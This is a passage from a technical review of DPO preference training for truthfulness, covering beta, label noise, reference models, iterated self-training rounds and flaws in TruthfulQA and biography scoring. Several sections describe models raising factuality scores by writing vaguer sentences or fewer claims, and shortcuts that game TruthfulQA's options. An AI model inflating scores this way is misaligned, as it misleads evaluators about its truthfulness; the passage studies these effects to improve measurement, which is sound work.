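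The table shows the loss and the push, meaning beta times the middle factor.

| Gap (u − v) | Loss, beta 0.1 | Push, beta 0.1 | Loss, beta 0.5 | Push, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.043 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| 6 | 0.437 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The larger beta gives a larger gradient at first, but that gradient shrinks sooner as the gap grows, and beyond a gap of about 5 the smaller beta gives the larger gradient. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient, so the shrinking probably matters more than the initial difference.

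This weighting can amplify labelling errors. Suppose the policy has learned from other pairs to rank true answers higher, and its margin on a pair with reversed labels is −3. That pair gets a weight of 0.95, twenty times the weight of a correctly labelled pair with a margin of +3. Late in training, DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs whose labels still disagree with the policy's ranking, including mislabelled ones.

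### Why a fixed label weakens beta

The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the policy only if the preferences are less than certain. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 95% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 3, a 99.9% preference to about 7, and a certain one to infinity. DPO treats a pair with one fixed label as a certain preference, so the pair's loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows, at any beta.

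*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) points out that when one answer always wins, the best policy under DPO gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however large beta is. Beta then affects how fast the policy moves but not where it would end up. The learning rate, the number of steps, or other pairs that pull the opposite way keep the policy from getting there.

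Self-generated pairs are nearly always of this kind. FactTune-MC, for example, labels every pair of biographies with the same certainty, however close their scores are. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues repeated GRATH's DPO step several times, updating the reference model each time, and the model's TruthfulQA MC2 score became NaN (not a number). They suspect that the model had overfitted to its pairs and moved so far from the original that it gave ordinary fluent text almost no probability.

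They mention stopping early and IPO, the alternative loss that Azar and colleagues propose, as possible remedies. For a single pair, IPO is

loss = (u − v − 1/(2β))²

This sets a target gap of 5 at a beta of 0.1 and 1 at a beta of 0.5. For the pair with a gap of 3, the loss is 4 at both betas, but training widens the gap at the smaller beta and narrows it at the larger one. With DPO, the loss on a pair always falls as that pair's gap widens.

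### What wrong labels do

If a judge labels the same pair many times and gets the order wrong 20% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference is 80%, which requires a margin of ln 4, or 1.39. The best gap is therefore ln(4)/β, about 13.9 at a beta of 0.1 and 2.8 at a beta of 0.5. The inconsistent labels make the gap finite, but at a beta of 0.1 the odds still shift by a factor of about a million. With IPO, the same 20% of wrong labels would lower the target at a beta of 0.1 from 5 to 3.

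Self-generated data seldom contains repeated judgements of the same pair. If a pair's only label is wrong, the loss treats the wrong order as certain. Similar pairs can partly substitute for repeated judgements, because the model can't easily learn opposite preferences from them, but this helps only when the errors are scattered, not when they reflect a consistent misconception.

Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO, proposed a simple correction in a 2023 note. Conservative DPO assumes that a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and mixes the loss for the stated order with the loss for the reverse:

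loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(β(u − v)) − ε · log σ(−β(u − v))

Even for a pair with a single label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 13.9 when ε is 0.2 and beta is 0.1. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) subtracts the reverse loss instead of adding it, and divides by 1 − 2ε. Averaged over random flips, the result equals the loss on clean labels. This removes the bias from the flips but doesn't limit the gap, because the clean loss doesn't limit it either. Mitchell's version is therefore the better choice when the main aim is to keep the policy near the reference model.

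Both corrections need an estimate of the error rate, which normally requires some known answers. They also assume that errors are random. When a model ranks its own answers, the errors are concentrated on the questions it is mistaken about, so a single error rate will be too high for most pairs and far too low for pairs from those questions.

A confidence score could be used to estimate how likely each pair is to be in the right order. FactTune-MC's scores have sampling noise of roughly 0.02, so two biographies whose scores differ by 0.02 have about a 76% chance of being in the right order. The best gap for that pair at a beta of 0.1 would be about 11.5. If the scores differ by 0.3, the order is practically certain. This would account for sampling noise but not for consistent misconceptions.

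Other methods change beta itself. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) set beta for each batch, raising it when the policy already separates the paired answers widely and lowering it when they are close. They found that adjusting beta for each pair made training unstable. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) adjust it for each pair by estimating how the separation between the two answers would change if beta were slightly different.

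Neither rule accounts for whether the label is correct. When a model ranks its own responses, it is most likely to get the order wrong on close pairs, and the rule in *β-DPO* lets the policy move furthest on those pairs. The opposite rule might therefore be safer for self-generated pairs.

### How the chosen answer can lose probability

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −10 for the chosen answer and −13 for the rejected one give the same loss as +1 and −2, although in the first case the chosen answer is 22,000 times less likely than before training. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which nobody has ranked.

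Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study this in *Unintentional Unalignment* and call it likelihood displacement. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Filtering out such pairs reduced the problem. The filter uses only the model's own activations, so it would suit self-generated pairs.

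*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related "squeezing effect". Lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer moves most of the freed probability to the most likely one. Suppose a model, asked when Yo-Yo Ma was born, gives 1953 a probability of 90%, the correct 1955 a probability of 8%, and 1951 a probability of 2%. One gradient step of size 1, aimed only at lowering the probability of 1951, raises 1953 to about 96% and cuts 1955 to about 4%, although nothing has ranked 1955 as worse.

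DPO also pushes the chosen answer's probability up. If the answers were single tokens with independent scores, that push would always outweigh any downward push, and 1955 would become more likely. Real answers are longer, and the same weights produce all of them, so the upward push on one text doesn't reliably offset the downward push on another.

A falling probability is not always harmful. If probability moves from "The glass breaks" to "The mirror will shatter", the model is as truthful as before. But factual questions usually have many more wrong answers than right ones, and the most likely answer outside the pair may be the misconception that the training was meant to remove. Neither a low loss nor a multiple-choice score that compares only listed answers can distinguish these cases, so one has to sample new answers and check them.

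This may be part of what went wrong in GRATH's second round, when the model's written answers got much worse. Chen and colleagues don't report the probabilities of the chosen answers, so this is a guess. Squeezing should be more likely with wrong answers the model was asked to write than with sampled ones, since the model might never have given the requested answers unprompted.

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) introduced DPO-Positive (DPOP) to counter the fall in the chosen answer's probability. DPOP subtracts an extra penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer's log-ratio drops below zero. The penalty applies whether or not the chosen answer is true.

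### Masking the wrong sentences

Long answers usually mix true and false sentences. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its sentences' log-ratios, so DPO also raises the probability of false sentences in the chosen answer and lowers the probability of true ones in the rejected answer. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by including only the true sentences of the chosen answer and the false sentences of the rejected answer in the sums.

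Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each of about 8,000 questions. ANAH-v2, a separate model trained to find false sentences, labelled the answers. Each preference pair consists of the answer to a question with the highest share of true sentences and the one with the lowest. The table gives the results on 177 questions about new topics, with scores in per cent. The last column, FActScore, is an independent check because it was not used to make the pairs.

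| Training | True sentences | False sentences | ANAH-v2 score | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2 | 19.4 |
| Plain DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4 | 23.4 |
| DPOP | 593 | 291 | 67.1 | – |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5 | 25.6 |

The mask added nine points on ANAH-v2, which also made the labels, but only two on FActScore. ANAH-v2 also counts a sentence with no factual content as true, so a model can raise its score by writing vaguer sentences. In a sample answer about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, the trained model writes several times that the object is significant and writes less about what it is made of. DPOP kept more true sentences than plain DPO but also more false ones, as one would expect from protecting the whole chosen answer.

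On biographies, which were not in the training data, the FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Correct claims per biography fell by 28% and incorrect ones by 52%, so here too part of the gain comes from generating fewer claims.

In one comparison, Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document while it wrote the candidates for the chosen answer, but not for the rejected one. This should have made the chosen answers truer, but the trained model scored 39.4%, ten points below the original model. Taking both answers from a different model gave 59.4%, also well short of 77.5%. Gu and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two prompts caused the drop to 39.4%. If so, DPO probably taught the model to imitate features that the document gave the chosen answers, which it can do without a document only by inventing details. GRATH also uses different instructions for the two answers,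 but within a single prompt.

Gu and colleagues tested only masks based on external labels, but a mask could also be based on the model's own confidence in each claim. Sentences with doubtful claims would then be left out, so they would count neither for nor against an answer.

### Flipping labels and demanding a wider gap

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* still compares whole answers but changes the pairs and the margin. Its method, F-DPO, starts from about 80,000 existing preference pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the researchers swap them. They then add deliberately corrupted answers and balance the mixture, which leaves 45,000 pairs. In 44% of these pairs a factual answer is preferred to a hallucinated one, in 33% both are factual,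 and in 22% both are hallucinated.

For the pairs that differ in factuality, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β · (u − v − λ))

and the recommended λ is 100. The paper doesn't give its beta, but the two parameters work only in combination. At a beta of 0.1, subtracting 100 from the gap means that the weight in the gradient starts at almost exactly 1 instead of 0.5 and stays there until the gap approaches 100. The push no longer fades, so beta hardly restrains the policy at all, and the length of training decides how far it moves. This would also explain why raising λ further brought little. At the same beta, the starting weight is already 0.88 with a λ of 20 and 0.99 with a λ of 50.

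The table gives hallucination rates, the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10. The last two columns are for AlpacaEval, a general set of 805 instructions.

| Model | Untouched | Plain DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: untouched | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
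| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

F-DPO improved six of the seven models on questions like those in training, but Gemma-2-2B got worse. AlpacaEval left little room for improvement, and three models got slightly worse on it. GPT-4o-mini both made the labels and gave the scores, and when labelling it was instructed to mark vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated too. TruthfulQA is a better test because it has its own answers. On TruthfulQA, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's MC1 from 50.0% to 58.5% and its MC2 from 35.7% to 53.1%, while plain DPO lowered MC1 to 47.2%.

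All of these labels are external, and a self-generated ranking has no equivalent way to correct backward pairs, but the experiment helps to show how much such pairs increase hallucination. With plain DPO, swapping the preferred and rejected responses in these pairs lowered Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate from 8.0% to 3.6% and Llama-3-8B's from 29.0% to 26.0%.

The researchers also removed the pairs in which both answers were hallucinated, which self-generated data is likely to contain in large numbers. Without these pairs, the hallucination rate rose for three of the five models and fell for two, and the average factuality score improved for four of the five. The researchers conclude that keeping the pairs gives better results, but on this mixed evidence the pairs do neither much good nor much harm, at least when they make up only a fifth of the data.

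### The beta values in the truthfulness studies

The beta values used for these results are hard to find. Chen and colleagues trained GRATH with the default settings of TRL, a widely used training library, but did not list them. TRL's documented default for beta is 0.1, so GRATH very probably used that value. Tian and colleagues explain what beta does in their preprint but give no number. Gu and colleagues list the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data, but not beta. The F-DPO paper reports experiments with nine values of λ but does not state beta.

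None of these four studies reports a sweep over beta. The nearest they come is a test in which Chen and colleagues tracked GRATH's scores during training and found that MC1 and MC2 rose until about the 1,000th step, then levelled off. Rafailov and colleagues varied beta from 0.05 to 5 in the original DPO work, but the task was writing positive film reviews.

A sweep over beta on self-generated pairs would show whether a larger beta protects a model from its own wrong labels or only slows training. Separating these effects would require comparing runs that have moved equally far from the reference model and counting the true and false statements in newly written answers. Each round of GRATH takes about an hour, so testing eight values of beta would take a working day.

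## The reference model and repeated rounds of training

DPO scores an answer by how far its probability moves away from the reference model's, so the result of training depends on the reference model. When training runs for several rounds, the reference can stay the same or be replaced by the latest model. In GRATH, replacing it led to larger gains at first but later caused training to break down.

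### Choosing the reference

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model made when DPO begins, and *Emergent Alignment* (2026) still describes this set-up. Rafailov and colleagues recommend it when that same model wrote the answers. If the model that wrote them isn't available, they fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference. GRATH's first round uses the chat model as it is. For FactTune, Tian and colleagues first fine-tune the model on all the sampled answers, good and bad, and then run DPO from the fine-tuned model.

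FactTune probably needs the extra step of fine-tuning on the samples because Llama-1 wrote its biographies with worked examples in the prompt. Without those examples, a base model may continue a request for a biography with almost any text. Fine-tuning makes the model likely to reply to the request alone with a biography. When Llama-2 trains on Llama-1's texts, this step also makes Llama-2 more likely to produce Llama-1's wording.

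The answers in a pair need to be reasonably likely under the reference model because the best policy multiplies that model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. With a beta of 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 22,000. An answer with a reference probability of 10⁻¹² would rise only to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the model would practically never write it. Training on a pair containing such an answer changes the model's behaviour mainly through side effects on other answers, such as squeezing. GRATH's "incorrect" answers could have this problem.

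The reference model's existing preferences also matter. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored. At a beta of 0.1, the better answer had the higher log-ratio in 71.8% of held-out pairs, but it had the higher probability in only 49.5%, up from 43.5% before training. DPO can therefore make a true answer more likely than it was but still less likely than the false one. Lowering beta to 0.01 raised the share of pairs in which the better answer had the higher probability to 60.5%. It also gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2, 16.25% compared with 14.03% at 0.1. At 0.005 the score fell to 12.36%, and another model in the study degenerated.

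### What a second round adds

Suppose that each round finds the best policy exactly and that the reward never changes. Leaving out the constant that makes probabilities add up to 1, the first round gives

p₁(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

With a fixed reference, the second round solves the same problem and returns the same policy. With a moving reference, p₁ takes the place of q:

p₂(y) ∝ p₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ q(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

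Each further round multiplies by the same factor, so after T rounds

p_T(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(T · r(y)/β) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/(β/T))

This is the policy that a single round would give with beta divided by T. Three rounds at a beta of 0.1 are equivalent to one round at 0.033.

In this example, a question has one true and one false answer, and the reference model gives the true one a probability of 0.30. The reward gap and beta are both 0.1, so each round with a moving reference multiplies the odds of the true answer by e, about 2.72. The table shows the probability of the true answer.

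| Label and reference | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, moving reference | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Correct label, fixed reference | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reversed label, moving reference | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Reversed label, fixed reference | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Updating the reference model each round amplifies whatever the labels favour. If 80 of 100 such questions have correct labels and 20 have reversed ones, the average probability of a true answer rises from 30% to 46%, then 62%, then 72% over three rounds. Meanwhile, on the 20 questions with reversed labels, the probability of a true answer falls nearly to zero.

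In practice, DPO with one fixed label per pair doesn't stop at the best policy for a finite reward. Widening the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers always lowers the loss, so a second round with the same reference can still change the model, but more slowly. Suppose the first round opened a gap of 30 for some pair. At a beta of 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient is now about 0.05. If the reference stays fixed, the next round starts from that weight. If the trained model becomes the reference, both log-ratios return to zero and the weight returns to 0.5, about ten times as high.

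### Ten rounds of GRATH

Chen and colleagues compared the two choices on Llama2-Chat-7B, renewing the "correct" answers before each round. With a moving reference, MC1 rose steeply over the first few rounds and usually peaked at the third or fourth run of DPO. Scores then fell on TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU. MC2 was undefined from what they call the third iteration. This may mean the fourth run, since they seem to count from the first renewal of the data.

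When the original model remained the reference, TruthfulQA scores rose steadily over ten rounds, MC2 stayed defined, and scores on the other three benchmarks hardly changed. The best TruthfulQA scores were lower than those reached with the moving reference.

The derivation predicts that, with a fixed reference model, training brings no gain after the first round. GRATH differs from the derivation because its chosen answers change between rounds and because 1,000 steps are not enough to fit a fixed set of labels fully. The new answers may matter more than the extra steps, because scores on the first set of pairs levelled off at around 1,000 steps. Training for 10,000 steps on the original pairs would settle which matters more.

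MC2 becomes undefined because of rounding. The score divides by the total probability of all the listed answers, and each answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The smallest positive number in 64-bit arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the probability of a 20-token answer rounds to zero once its tokens average a probability below roughly 10⁻¹⁶. In 32-bit arithmetic, an average below about 0.006 is enough. If the probabilities of all the listed answers round to zero, the score is zero divided by zero, and one such question among TruthfulQA's 817 makes the whole average undefined. MC1 remains defined because it only requires comparing the answers, which a program can do using the logarithms of their probabilities, since values such as −800 and −790 are easy to tell apart.

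This fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion that the model had moved too far from the original. It also means that MC2 can be very high just before it fails. If the correct answers have a combined probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ and the wrong ones 10⁻³⁰¹, the score is 91%, even though the model would effectively never write any of these answers.

Chen and colleagues advise keeping the original model as the reference if preserving other abilities matters most, and using the latest model for a few rounds if fast gains matter more. For truthfulness, keeping the original looks better than that advice implies. Updating the reference gave the higher multiple-choice scores, but it also led to the fall in correct written answers, which a fixed reference could avoid.

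### Updating the reference during training

The reference can also change within a single run. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, call this TR-DPO, for "trust region". A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update blends the two after every step:

new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference

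where the blend applies to the models' weights. For the Pythia models, an open family in which they used sizes from 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, their usual α was 0.6. At that value, the original model's share of the reference falls to 1% after five steps. The reference then trails the policy so closely that the log-ratios stay near zero and nearly every pair keeps a weight of about 0.5. Beta does little in that case beyond scaling the gradient, so the learning rate and the number of steps have to limit how far the model moves.

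One reason to update the reference is that DPO's gradient fades as the gap between chosen and rejected answers, measured relative to the reference, widens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead attributes the problem of a "stale" reference to a penalty for distance that grows until it dominates the loss and prevents further improvement, but DPO's loss has no separate penalty term. Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that the loss surface also flattens as the gap grows, so training can't easily reverse an early fall in the chosen answers' probability. In their account, moving the reference restores the curvature. In a toy problem, plain DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the training data, while TR-DPO made those sequences less likely and the chosen ones more likely.

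On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama-3 base model with 8 billion parameters scored 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. Plain DPO scored 18.2%, a figure taken from an earlier paper with the same set-up. The instruction-tuned version gained only about three points. With the Pythia models, GPT-4 preferred TR-DPO to plain DPO in only eight of twelve comparisons on dialogue and summaries.

They also found that lowering beta doesn't have the same effect. When models had moved equally far from the original, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher on qualities including correctness and helpfulness. If optimisation were exact, a moving reference and a lower beta would give the same result, so the path training takes must matter too.

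This is hard to reconcile with GRATH, where a moving reference led to collapse. The amount of data may explain the difference. The Llama-3 models trained on a large, varied preference set with external labels, whereas GRATH reused the same 1,092 questions in every round and labelled the answers itself. Gorbatovski and colleagues list smaller datasets among the cases that still need testing. Apart from GPT-4's ratings of correctness, their main results concern general quality, so they give little evidence about whether TR-DPO would make a model more truthful.

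### A stronger reference

The reference model doesn't have to be a version of the model being trained. Liu and colleagues tried using two models more capable than the one being trained. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores in per cent, each at the best beta.

| Model in training | Untouched | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
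| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference helped only when the two models were related. Mistral-7B did best with a model from its own family, and Tulu 2, which comes from Llama 2, did best with Llama 3. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 ended up worse than it began, and at betas of 0.1 and below it degenerated. Four combinations are weak evidence that this pattern holds generally. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 also scores 20.55% by itself, so even the best result was only a model about as good as its reference.

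With a suitable stronger reference, the best beta was 1, far above the 0.01 or 0.02 that worked best when the model served as its own reference. This may be because a higher beta increases the reference's effect on how much each pair counts in the gradient. With a separate reference, the gap between the log-ratios is no longer zero at the start of training. It measures how much more the policy favours the chosen answer than the reference does. If the reference favours the chosen answer by 5 more than the policy does on the log scale, the pair starts with a weight of 0.99 at a beta of 1. If it favours the rejected answer by 5 more, the weight is below 0.01. At a beta of 0.1, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38.

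This would help with self-generated pairs, because a more truthful reference at a high beta would give almost no weight to many of the pairs whose labels are backwards. Liu and colleagues measured only instruction following, so it is unclear whether this would work for truthfulness. The training would also no longer rely on the model's own judgement alone. The model would still rank the answers itself, but a different model would determine how much each pair counts.

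### Losses without a reference

A second model takes up memory and computing time, and some methods drop it. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the log-ratio with the answer's average log probability per token. If a and b are these averages for the chosen and the rejected answer, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β · (a − b) − γ)

where γ is a margin that encourages a wider separation. The average keeps long answers from losing merely because they have more tokens.

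SimPO trains the model to make the better answer more probable than the worse one, which DPO often fails to achieve. This is an attractive goal for truthfulness, since a user sees what the model is likely to write and not how far its probabilities have moved. DPO gives all pairs the same weight at the start of training, while SimPO gives the most weight to pairs where the rejected answer is the more probable one. This focuses training on the misconceptions that need correcting if the labels are right, but a wrong label makes SimPO push hardest against a true answer that the model was already more likely to give.

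Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine preference training with supervised fine-tuning. As *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it, with A and B as the average per-token probabilities (the exponentials of a and b), the loss is

loss = −log A − λ · log σ(log(A/(1 − A)) − log(B/(1 − B)))

The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. The second compares odds instead of probabilities because, according to Hong and colleagues, a ratio of probabilities suppresses the rejected answers too harshly when both kinds of training happen at once. The first term is a drawback for self-generated pairs because it teaches the chosen answer even when it is false. In GRATH, fine-tuning on the "correct" answers alone mostly lowered TruthfulQA scores.

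Meng and colleagues report that SimPO consistently beats earlier methods, including DPO. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the outcome of such a comparison depended on DPO's beta. ORPO scored 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2, more than the 13.42% of Zephyr, a DPO model trained at a beta of 0.1, but less than the 16.25% that DPO reached at 0.01. When they removed the reference from DPO without adding SimPO's averaging, the best score was 12.84%, and the answers were twice as long as with ordinary DPO. So a reference-free loss needs something else to restrain the model, and a fair comparison needs a well-chosen beta for both methods.

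### Labelling the next round with the last one's log-ratios

After a round of DPO, the log-ratios can be used to judge responses. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called DICE. This Chen is not the Chen of GRATH. DICE starts from a model already trained with DPO on external preferences, and each round has four steps.

1. The current model writes 16 answers to each prompt.
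2. Each answer gets a score, beta times its log-ratio between the current model and that model's own reference, minus a penalty for length.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
4. DPO trains on these pairs, mixed with some of the original external ones, and the current model becomes the new reference.

The derivation above shows that, under exact optimisation, beta times the log-ratio is the previous round's reward, up to a constant. Using it as the next reward repeats the same multiplication. In the worked example, the true answer would go from 0.54 to 0.76 if the first round had favoured it, and from 0.14 to 0.05 if it hadn't. The log-ratios add no new evidence about which answer is true. They can still help by applying what the model learned in the first round to new answers, and the replayed pairs keep some outside information in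 the training data.

Labels taken from log-ratios also extend the side effects of earlier training. Without the length penalty, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The penalty cut the difference to 21 characters and raised the Zephyr model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 13.32% to 18.88% with no replayed pairs. If GRATH's first round mainly taught a style of answering, labels taken from its log-ratios would favour that style too.

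The log-ratio ranked the model's own answers fairly well. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preferences. The next table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores in per cent. "Model as judge" means that the model is prompted to grade its own answers from 0 to 5. "Old pairs" means further DPO on pairs from the original training.

| Model and labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
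|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Zephyr, model as judge | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Zephyr, old pairs, fixed reference | 12.69 | 13.40 | 4.96 | – |
| Zephyr, old pairs, moving reference | 12.69 | 13.40 | 4.58 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Llama-3-8B, model as judge | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, old pairs, fixed reference | 18.20 | 20.22 | 21.04 | – |
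| Llama-3-8B, old pairs, moving reference | 18.20 | 22.29 | 22.50 | – |

DICE lost most of its gain in the third round on both models. The rows for old pairs also compare fixed and moving references, this time on the same data. The moving reference was one or two points better on Llama-3. On Zephyr the choice made almost no difference, because repeating the old pairs ruined the model either way. So a fixed reference does not always prevent damage from stale data.

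These scores measure how well a model follows instructions, so GRATH remains the more direct evidence on truthfulness. The researchers also tuned beta and the share of replayed pairs on AlpacaEval 2 itself, although the same settings also worked on a second benchmark.

### How many rounds

GRATH's MC1 peaked after three or four runs of DPO, but its written answers were already worse after two. DICE peaked after two rounds, or three counting the initial DPO run. Chen, Liu and colleagues note that two other self-training methods, Self-Rewarding Language Models and SPPO, also improved only up to the third round. They reused the same prompts in each round and suspect that new ones would help. On this evidence, one round is the safe choice when training for truthfulness with a moving reference, and after a second round, newly written answers need checking.

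The number of rounds and beta should also be chosen together. In theory, two rounds with a moving reference at a beta of 0.1 let the model move about as far from its starting point as one round at 0.05. A study that reports a gain from a second round should therefore include a single round with a lower beta and the same number of steps. GRATH has no such control, so part of its second-round gain could come from letting the model move further rather than from better pairs.

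A rule for when to stop training needs a measure that the training doesn't optimise. Liu and colleagues picked their checkpoints by the loss on held-out pairs, which is reasonable when the labels are external. When the model generates the labels itself, that loss measures only how well it agrees with its earlier judgements. Agreement among samples is no better, since it rises during a collapse. The average log probability of ordinary human-written text needs no answer key, and it would probably have revealed GRATH's breakdown before MC2 became undefined. But it can't detect a model that stays fluent while becoming more certain of its mistakes. Detecting that requires setting aside a few hundred questions with known answers and having the model answer them in its own words after each round. Training should stop when the number of correct answers falls or the number of false ones rises.

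## How the gains are measured and how far they can be trusted

Most of the evidence that models become more truthful by training on preference pairs they generate comes from multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA and the percentage of correct facts in biographies the models write. A model can raise its TruthfulQA score by learning how the benchmark words true answers, and its biography score by leaving out facts it is unsure of.

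### From probabilities to a score

Suppose a TruthfulQA question has two correct answers and three false ones. A model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the false ones 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Its MC2 score is the correct answers' share of the total probability, 0.03/0.08, or 0.375. It scores 0 on MC1 because its most probable answer is false.

The five answers have a combined probability of 0.08, so the model would write something else 92% of the time. Neither score depends on whether those other answers are true, because the model only chooses among answers that people wrote.

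Details unrelated to truth also affect the scores. The standard method, which *TruthFlow* (2025) describes, uses the probability of an answer's whole text, so longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a five-token answer gets 0.031 and a ten-token answer 0.001. Training that changes the typical length of a model's answers can therefore change its scores. The number of answers on the list also matters. A model that gave all five answers the same probability would score 0.4 on MC2, and adding a reworded copy of one false answer would lower that to 0.33.

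Not all papers define MC2 the same way. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines it as the share of questions on which the correct answers together get more probability than the false ones. Under that definition, the question above would score 0 instead of 0.375, and a model that gave the correct answers 51% of the probability on every question would score 100% instead of 51%.

Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that have not seen its questions, either in training or as examples in the prompt. GRATH's main experiment meets this condition because the standard prompt contains no test questions. Zhang and colleagues, however, trained on 41 of the test questions.

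The larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but it is unclear what the model learned. With 817 questions, the sampling error on MC1 is under two percentage points, and GRATH gained 11 points in its first round.

### Right answers without the question

One of TruthfulQA's questions is whether water can be turned into wine. One option is "no", and the others are that miracles allow it, that Jesus did it, and that it can happen. Only one option can be correct, but if either of the first two "yes" answers were correct, the third would be too. The answer must therefore be "no", and one can work this out without knowing anything about wine.

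In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja examined 256 questions for such shortcuts. Their program used a language model to find options that imply other options or stand out from the rest, without showing the model the question. The program picked the right answer about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22% for guessing. They estimate that a flawless version would reach about 80%.

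*New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), from TruthfulQA's creators, responds with a version that has one correct and one false answer per question. It argues that past results are probably still valid, because nearly all models did better with two options than with the original list. If the extra options gave the answer away, capable models should have done better with the original list. This is weak evidence, since guessing alone scores 50% with two options and about 20% with five.

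A better reason to think this flaw did little to inflate GRATH's scores is that spotting the odd one out requires seeing all the options together, while the standard MC1 and MC2 calculations score each answer separately. Cues in the wording of a single answer are more of a problem, because they work even when the model sees one answer at a time.

The two-option version still contains such cues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It was right 83% of the time on questions it hadn't trained on. Some of that accuracy could come from knowledge rather than cues, because many of the answers restate the question. For example, a model can judge the claim that water cannot be turned into wine without seeing the question.

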